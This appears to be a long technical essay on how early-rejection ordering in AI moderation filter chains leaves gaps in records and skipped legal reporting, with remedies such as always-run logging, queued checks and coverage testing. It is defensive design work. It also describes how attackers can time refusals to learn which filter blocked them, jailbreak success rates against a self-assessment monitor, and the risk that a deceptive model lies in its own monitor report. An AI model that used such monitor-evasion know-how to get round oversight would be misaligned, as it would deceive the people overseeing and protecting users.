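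It is unclear how far this covers a chatbot. Refusing to answer the role-play message about pathogens doesn't clearly restrict the visibility of anything, since nobody else was going to see the message. Suspending the account after three strikes is covered if the service counts as a hosting service.

The statement must give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", in the text reproduced on Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* page. It must also name the legal or contractual ground relied on. If the service suspended the account because of three strikes from J, it relied on those strikes. It can't have relied on B, a filter that never ran, so naming only the first ground it found is probably enough.

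The argument for naming more grounds rests on Article 17(4), which requires the statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and to allow the user to appeal effectively. Suppose the service suspends a novelist for prompt attacks and the novelist wins an appeal. The service then runs B on the same messages for the first time, gets three rejections and suspends the account again. The novelist now needs a second appeal, on a ground the service could have found before it wrote the first statement. Both statements were accurate, so the service has probably complied, but the novelist could not contest both grounds in one appeal.

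GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that a statement must identify the specific content and give enough detail for users to understand the main facts behind the decision. By that standard, the example service would have to identify the three messages that led to the strikes, which it couldn't do if W never ran after J's rejections.

Online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' content available to the public, must also send their statements to a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires each statement to give one ground (illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms) and one category. Further categories are optional, as is a field for noting that content removed under the terms was also illegal. A platform that stops at the first ground can therefore complete the form correctly, but totals from the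 database may then depend on the order of the platform's filters, as the category counts did in the hypothetical month. The database doesn't contain the moderated content, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so researchers can't use it to look for a second ground.

Article 18 of the DSA also requires a hosting service to notify the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Husovec concludes that providers' moderation processes need a step for flagging such cases. A high score from B might raise that suspicion about the pathogen message, but J's finding that someone used a role-play trick would not. If J stops the chain, the service may never become aware of anything it would have to report.

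### When the hash match never runs

US federal law also bases its reporting duty on what a provider knows. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider must report to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of facts that point to child sexual abuse material.

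Providers don't have to monitor, scan or search all their users' content, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. A provider that knowingly fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. A provider that sends a report must also preserve the reported material for one year.

In the example chain, H runs second, so only L can prevent a hash match. If an account that has reached its limit uploads a known abuse image, L rejects the request and H never compares the image with the library.

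Ordering the checks to save time could make the gap much wider. Suppose the operator adds a general nudity classifier that takes 20 ms and rejects 2% of uploads, while H takes 1 ms and finds a match in one upload per million. The classifier takes 1,000 ms per rejection and H takes 1,000,000 ms, so the rule for the fastest order puts the classifier first. It then rejects the abuse image as ordinary nudity, so H never runs and the child-safety team receives no report.

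On one reading, the provider has obeyed the law. It knows only that a program scored an upload as nudity, and that score doesn't indicate the person's age. The law doesn't require providers to match hashes at all, so it's hard to see why skipping the match for uploads the provider has already refused would be an offence. Without a report, this law doesn't require the provider to preserve the image either, so the provider may delete it.

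On the other reading, the provider has defeated the law's purpose, which is "to reduce the proliferation of online child sexual exploitation" and to prevent such exploitation. The provider kept the image from the model but didn't compare it with its own library, which would have identified it in a millisecond. As a result, the child in the image gets no help, investigators learn nothing about someone who possesses abuse material, the user keeps the account, and the evidence may be gone.

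The first reading is legally stronger, because the duty to report requires actual knowledge and the statement of purpose doesn't add a separate duty. The provider's motive could change the answer, because under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An engineer who puts the nudity classifier first to save time isn't wilfully blind, but a manager who does so because hash matches lead to reports comes closer. It's uncertain how the doctrine would apply to a law that leaves providers free not to search.

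The case would be harder if a classifier trained to detect child sexual abuse material rejected the upload before H ran. The provider would then have a high score for the material the law covers, but it is unclear whether a score that no person has read counts as actual knowledge. If a reviewer looked at the image and recognised it as abuse, the provider would know.

### OpenAI's advice and its own practice

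Developers could create this gap with existing tools. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that developers can call from their own products, checks text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. An abuse image could at most trigger a more general category. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, warns that the API does not replace dedicated detection of abuse material and advises developers whose products handle images or video to consider hash matching.

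The guide also suggests blocking keywords and web addresses associated with abuse material, and using layered detection for riskier products. It doesn't specify an order for the layers, or whether the others should still run after one blocks a request. Suppose a message contains a blocked keyword and has a known abuse image attached. A developer who installed every recommended layer could still miss the image if the keyword filter stopped the later checks, even though the keyword was a strong reason to check the attachment. OpenAI describes its recommendations as a starting point, not as legal advice.

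OpenAI does more than US law requires in its own services. It scans uploads and states that its child safety team reports "all instances of CSAM [child sexual abuse material], including uploads and requests", to NCMEC. "All instances" can only mean those that OpenAI has detected. In an account of its reporting in early 2025, OpenAI refers more exactly to material that "is identified on our platforms". OpenAI does not specify in either statement whether hash matching also runs on an upload that another filter has rejected.

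OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports and 126,226 pieces of reported content for January to June 2026. OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once, and it counts follow-up reports, so the number of reports isn't the number of offenders. Outsiders can't use either figure to estimate how many abuse images went unmatched because another filter had rejected them first.

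OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, a set of policy proposals, also aims to make reports more useful to investigators and help them act more quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*, reports would contain extra detail, including the prompts people used to generate the material. A provider that discards the text of refused requests would have no prompts to include.

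### The duty to keep less

Running every filter and storing every verdict would fill many of these gaps, but it could conflict with EU data protection law. The data minimisation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. A prompt linked to a user's account is personal data, and so is a filter's score for that prompt.

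In the hypothetical month, running B on the 10,000 requests that J rejected would store scores for 8,500 that had nothing to do with biology. Because the service had already refused all 10,000, it couldn't justify the extra scores as necessary for deciding whether to answer. It would need another purpose, such as enforcing its account rules or measuring B's accuracy, and could keep only what that purpose required. Each extra check could also raise a false alarm, such as a suspicion of weapons research recorded on a novelist's account.

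A legal duty to keep a record gives the provider a reason to process personal data, as Husovec points out about statements of reasons. The AI Act's six-month minimum works similarly, and datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls it a "legal baseline" for how long to keep data. But Articles 19 and 26 allow other law to override that minimum, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". A provider therefore can't treat the AI Act as permission to keep everything, and the Act gives little support for storing verdicts from filters that the provider had no duty to run.

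Data minimisation is a much weaker reason for leaving out the fact that a filter didn't run, because the entry "B: not evaluated" reveals almost nothing about the user. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so recording a pass from a filter that never ran could be a breach.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can also order a company to keep or produce records in a particular case. The Omnibus gives new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems. The office may order a company to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for assessing compliance, give access to its systems, and explain them. But an order can't recover the text of refused requests if the company has already deleted it.

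Under the same law, a company can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. It could therefore be fined for handing over a log that shows passes from filters that never ran, even if no rule required the filters to run.

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC is relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

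A subpoena for documents can't produce a result from a filter that never ran. But the law on deceptive practices also covers what a company tells its customers. If the example service advertised that it checks every upload against known abuse material, but H never ran on uploads that L had refused, the advertisement would be false, even though 2258A doesn't require the check.

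## Ways to keep complete records while still rejecting early

A service can refuse a message as soon as one filter rejects it and still record what the other filters find. It can send the user the refusal first, then run the remaining filters and write the record.

### A record writer that always runs

Java, Python and many other languages have a "finally" block, which runs no matter how the code before it ends. If a programmer puts W in such a block after the rest of the example chain, W runs whether the chain ends in an answer, a rejection or a crash. In the hypothetical month, W would write 1,000,000 records instead of 989,500.

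Each record should start with every filter marked "not evaluated". Just before calling a filter, the program changes that filter's entry to "started", then replaces "started" with the verdict when the filter returns one. For the role-play message about pathogens, the record ends with a rejection from J and "not evaluated: J rejected" for B and O. If B crashes during a call, its entry stays at "started", and W stores that as an error.

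A finally block doesn't run if the server loses power, and it can't run while a filter hangs. A time limit on each filter solves the hanging problem. To reveal runs cut short by a power loss, the service can write an opening entry when a request arrives and a closing entry at the end. An opening entry without a closing one then shows that the run was interrupted. This requires a second write per request. The operator also has to decide whether, when W fails (for instance because its storage is full), the service should refuse requests until W recovers or answer them without a record.

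The same block can release token quota that an early stop would otherwise leave reserved. It can't supply B's missing verdict, but it saves the message so that someone can run B on it later.

### Collecting every verdict before deciding

Web firewalls faced this choice before AI services did. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules that firewalls use to recognise attacks on websites. In its original mode, the first rule that matched a request blocked it. CRS's *Self-Contained Mode* now discourages this, and since version 3.0 the default has been anomaly scoring, in which individual rules detect attacks but never block them. CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes the sequence:

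1. The firewall runs every rule that examines the request. Each match adds points and usually writes a log entry with the rule's ID and the data that matched.
2. If the total reaches the inbound threshold, the firewall refuses the request.
3. Otherwise the website produces a response, and the firewall runs every rule that examines responses.
4. If the response's total reaches the outbound threshold, the firewall withholds it.

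A match is worth five, four, three or two points, depending on its severity, and the default inbound threshold is five. One critical match is therefore enough for a refusal, as is a three-point warning combined with a two-point notice.

Adding up points gives too much weight to attacks that many rules cover. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in web form input, so one such attack can score 15 or 20. A rare attack that only one rule covers scores five at most. A moderation service would have the same problem if it added the scores of two prompt-attack classifiers with similar training, because it would count the same suspicion twice. An operator who only wants complete records can avoid this by keeping the rule that a single rejection is enough to refuse a message, and applying it after both J and B have finished.

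CRS also offers early blocking, which is off by default. It adds a blocking decision after the firewall checks a request's headers and before it checks the body. Points only accumulate, so the firewall would eventually refuse any request that has already reached the threshold. Stopping there skips most of the rules and protects the server from attacks hidden in the body. But CRS warns that early blocking "can cause potential alerts to be hidden", which leaves investigators with an incomplete picture of an attack.

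Early rejection also hides false alarms. After an engineer fixes a false alarm from a header rule, the same request goes on to the body rules and may set off another that nobody had seen. In the example chain, engineers who stop J from rejecting a novelist's message may then discover that B rejects it.

On Linux, programs such as login verify users through a stack of Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM). The administrator arranges the stack and chooses a keyword for each module that determines what happens after it runs. The last column here shows each keyword in the short-circuit notation, based on the definitions in Linux-PAM's *PAM.CONF(5)*, where x is the module and y is the rest of the stack.

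| Keyword | If the module fails | If the module succeeds | Closest expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | PAM runs the remaining modules, then refuses | PAM continues | x & y |
| requisite | PAM refuses immediately | PAM continues | x && y |
| sufficient | PAM ignores the failure and continues | PAM accepts immediately, unless an earlier required module failed | x \|\| y |

The choice between "required" and "requisite" also affects what an attacker learns. Red Hat's *16.3.2. Control Flag* says that "required" notifies users of a failure only after all the modules have finished, while "requisite" notifies them immediately with a message that reflects the first failure. Linux-PAM cautions that an immediate return might reveal which accounts exist, but it can also stop a user from typing a password over an unsafe connection.

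A moderation chain can leak information in a similar way. If filter J takes 1 ms and filter B takes 20 ms, an attacker who times enough refusals may work out which filter caused them and rewrite the message to get past it. If both filters always finish before the chain responds, the timing no longer reveals which one rejected the message.

In PAM's terms, the example service could make L requisite and J and B required, which is L && (J & B). In the hypothetical month, the extra runs of B would add about 1% to the time J and B take, but far more during a flood of attacks. They would fill the gaps in B's log and the biology counter. O would still have nothing to examine, because M never answers a refused message.

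### Running the skipped checks after the refusal

If B is slow, the service can refuse the message on J's verdict alone and put it in a queue. A separate program then runs B on the queued messages and adds the verdicts to the records. The user doesn't wait for B, and the operator can run it when the servers are less busy.

The account that sent ten requests for help with biological harm would now get its flags, but late. If the queue takes five minutes, the account may have sent all ten before B examines the first. J has rejected them all, so the delay does no harm unless, during those five minutes, the account also sends something that every filter misses.

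The program has to give B the text as it stood at B's place in the chain, including any masking of personal data, so that the late verdict matches the one B would have given. It also has to store each flag under the request's ID. Otherwise, a job that fails halfway and runs again could add a second flag for the same message.

The service has to keep the refused text until B has read it, which some business customers do not allow. One solution is to queue the refused messages in the customer's own cloud, where Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already store conversations, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). The customer would then have to pay to store and protect the queue.

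### Claude's self-assessment

Anthropic's self-assessment, in which Claude reviews each conversation after it responds, is an offline monitor. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

The method needs little extra computation because the conversation is still in the model's KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Claude only has to read a short instruction and write a few tokens, while a separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the added computation at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate safety models.

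Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments based on the company's full safety rules, and Claude learned to imitate them. The training counted only errors in the assessment, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful requests in the examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using a valid format, correctly identifying violations, their category and subcategory, and any refusal, and choosing a priority close to the one Claude Mythos Preview chose.

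The detection rates on Claude Fable 5 (78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with 1% false positives) measure agreement with a stronger classifier, so they don't account for harm that both models miss. The results depend heavily on the model's ability. 凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate. When researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud cases, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden subjects.

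Self-assessment did poorly as a live filter. Attackers succeeded 54% of the time with it, compared with 79% without it. An attacker who is refused knows the attempt failed and can keep rewording the message until it gets through. An offline monitor gives no such feedback, so the same detector can be much more useful when it only flags messages.

Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. Some grouping is necessary because a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations. The monitor found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool,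 to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before proposing a fake investment. It has also caught attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and agents taking actions their users hadn't authorised.

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that jailbreaks Claude may also distort its judgement of the conversation. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already influenced it. In the cases Anthropic found, self-assessment caught misuse that other methods missed, but those cases don't show how often a successful jailbreak also spoils the assessment. O’Shei expects operators to keep independent checks alongside self-assessment, which seems right, especially for misconduct by the model itself, since a model that deceives its user could also lie in its report.

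Zhang and colleagues describe the assessment as running "after each of Claude's responses", so it can't be relied on to fill the gap J leaves. The wording doesn't make clear what happens when an output classifier stops an answer partway, or when a triggered classifier hands the conversation to a less capable model.

An operator could extend the method to refused messages by giving M the message and asking it to assess the message instead of answering it. The overhead would exceed the usual 2%, because M would have to process the message from the beginning, with no cached text. This would also expose M to attackers' prompts that the filter had blocked, so M should have no access to tools during the assessment.

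### Completing a random sample

B is fast enough to run on every rejected message. Checking the 10,000 that J rejected in the hypothetical month would take 200 seconds of processor time. A human reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 167 hours, so the operator may prefer to run slow checks on a random sample.

Suppose the service gives each message that J rejects a 10% chance of going on to B. Of the 1,500 hidden biology requests, B then finds 150 on average. Multiplying its count by ten gives an unbiased estimate, which means that it would be right on average over many months. With K hidden requests and a sampling rate of s, the standard error, or typical size of the miss, is

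√(K(1 − s)/s)

For K = 1,500 and s = 0.1, the standard error is √13,500, or about 116, so the estimate would fall between 1,270 and 1,730 about 95% of the time. Adding the 500 biology requests that B rejected in the normal way gives a total of 2,000, give or take about 230. Without the sample, a reader of the logs could tell only that the total was between 500 and 10,500.

| Share of J's rejections that B also checks | Messages checked | Standard error | Chance that an account with ten biology requests gets three flags |
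|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 385 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 116 | 7% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 67 | 47% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

As the last column shows, a sample good enough for statistics can be almost useless for enforcing rules against individual accounts. It is also unsuitable for finding rare, serious content. If five of the rejected uploads contained known abuse images, a 10% sample would have a 59% chance of missing all five.

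The operator can improve the estimate by sampling a larger share of the messages that are likely to be harmful. Suppose 2,000 of the rejected messages contain a biological term, and 1,400 of the 1,500 biology requests are among them. B checks 40% of those 2,000 messages and 2.5% of the other 8,000, for a total of 1,000 checks, as before. Each biology request that B finds in the first group counts as 2.5, and each one in the second group counts as 40. The standard error falls from 116 to 77.

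The choice of which messages to check has to be random, and users must not be able to predict it. If engineers only check messages that look interesting, they can't generalize the results to all messages. The record should also include each message's chance of selection, because later analysts need it to weight the results correctly.

### Putting reportable checks first

A check whose result creates a legal duty should run before any filter that could reject the upload first. In the earlier example, the rule for the fastest order put H last, so a nudity classifier rejected a known abuse image before H could match it. Moving H to the front adds an average of only 0.02 ms of processor time per upload, or 20 seconds per million uploads, because H would have run on 98% of them anyway.

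Putting the hash check (H) ahead of the rate limit (L) is harder to justify, because L protects the other filters from floods of requests. The operator could use two limits, a high one before H that only stops floods and the normal one after it. An ordinary user who has run out of requests would still have an uploaded file checked, while the first limit would stop a program sending thousands of files an hour. The service could store the files that the first limit rejects and match them later.

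Reordering the checks can keep only some of them from being skipped, because an early rejection still skips the checks that come after it. Reordering also doesn't help with new abuse images, which hash matching (H) can't detect.

### Separate switches and known test inputs

Each filter needs one setting for whether it runs and logs, and another for whether its rejections block anything. Engineers can then turn off blocking for a test and keep the log. They could not do this on Anthropic's feedback platforms, where a single flag controlled both. Users of CRS get a similar effect by setting a very high threshold, even 10,000 points, on a new firewall. All the rules run and log their matches, but almost nothing scores high enough to be blocked. The users then correct the false alarms and lower the threshold in steps.

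If a filter logs only its rejections, its log looks the same whether the filter found nothing or was off. CRS (2026) explains in a guide to upgrading that the default reporting level in version 4 includes near misses, which are requests that scored some points but stayed below the threshold. The highest level reports every request. This produces far more log data, but it makes a missing entry a reliable sign that a check did not run.

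Even separate switches can be set wrongly, so the operator should regularly send test messages that a working filter is certain to reject. Antivirus companies have long had a harmless standard file for this purpose, the EICAR test file. Test messages have to travel by every route that real users take. The Next Web reported that for eleven months Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms. Test messages sent only through the public API would have missed this fault, because the classifiers would have flagged them normally. One test message a day on the feedback platforms would have exposed the fault on the first day, provided that someone was checking whether it was flagged.

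Testing with a made-up code word shows only that the filter is connected. To test a trained classifier such as B, the operator needs to send a realistic request and check the log for B's entry. A refusal alone doesn't show that B is on, because M may refuse a dangerous request by itself.

An experiment in *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, gave the input and output checks one combined score, which can't show which of the two blocked more interactions. The researchers turned on both sets of checks together and counted an interaction as blocked if either prevented delivery. They also tested the model without these checks, which shows how much the checks together add to the model's own refusals.

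Test messages need their own account and a label in the records, so that they don't inflate the misuse figures or trigger a false report to the authorities. The filters must not be able to see the label, or the test would no longer show how they handle real users' messages.

### Testing a filter hidden behind another

The role-play message about pathogens is a poor test of B because J rejects it first, so the service would refuse the message even if B were broken. Engineers say J masks B, meaning B's verdict can't change the outcome when J rejects.

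Aviation engineers address this problem with a standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies to the software whose failure would be most dangerous in flight. Its central requirement is that, for each condition, a pair of tests must show that changing that condition alone changes the decision. Hayhurst's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* gives a five-step method that an official can use to check a company's claim to have met the standard.

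To show this for B, an engineer needs one message that every filter passes and another that only B rejects. The first message can be reused for every filter, so five filters need six tests, although their verdicts could combine in 32 ways.

| Test | Filter that rejects | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | None | Answer |
| The same question from an account at its limit | L | Refusal |
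| A harmless image whose hash the engineers have added to a test library | H | Refusal |
| A role-play prompt on a harmless subject | J | Refusal |
| A plain request for help with biological harm | B | Refusal |
| A request to repeat a harmless phrase that only O forbids | O | Withheld answer |

The fifth test works only if J passes the message, so the engineer has to check J's verdict as well as B's. If J starts to reject the message after an update, the test will succeed for the wrong reason.

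These six tests are enough to check the decision, but none of them uses a message that two filters would both reject, which is the case where early stopping changes the records. The engineer should therefore add the role-play message about pathogens as a seventh test and check the resulting record, strikes and flags against the design. With a plain J && B, the entry for B should be "not evaluated: J rejected", while with J & B it should be a rejection and a score.

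MC/DC also can't show how well B recognises disguised requests, since B receives only the ones J misses. To measure that, the engineer has to run B directly on messages that J has rejected.

### The example chain, redesigned

With R for the new flood limit, the redesigned filters and model run in this order:

C = R && H && L && (J & B) && (M ∘ O)

As before, M ∘ O means "run M, then O", and W runs whatever C returns:

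(W ∘ T) ◁ C ▷ (W ∘ F)

W opens the record before R runs, and a finally block closes it and refunds unused quota. Every filter has a time limit. If J or B fails, the program records an error and counts the failure as a rejection, but lets the other filter finish.

H now runs before the normal rate limit, and J and B run side by side. During a flood, the operator can change J & B to J && B and queue the messages that B skips. If the queue grows too long, the operator can queue only a random tenth of them. J and B also check a random tenth of the requests that L refuses, so the operator can estimate how many attacks come from accounts over their limit.

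Each refused message adds one general violation to the account counters, plus one biology flag if B rejected it. W stores the verdicts separately from the messages, so an analyst can count rejections without reading anyone's text, and the service can delete the text sooner. The seven tests run every hour on each route into the service.

The role-play message about pathogens now leaves a different set of entries:

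| | Original chain | Redesigned chain |
|---|---|---|
| J | Rejection and a strike | Rejection and a strike |
| B | Nothing | Rejection, a score and a flag |
| M | Nothing | "Not started: J and B rejected" |
| O | Nothing | "Not evaluated: no answer" |
| W | A record only if the programmer made W run after rejections | A complete record |
| Time until the refusal, counting only J and B | 1 ms | 20 ms |

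If the same account sends two more such messages that day, the service suspends it after the third. The colleague who searches B's log for biological requests finds all three.
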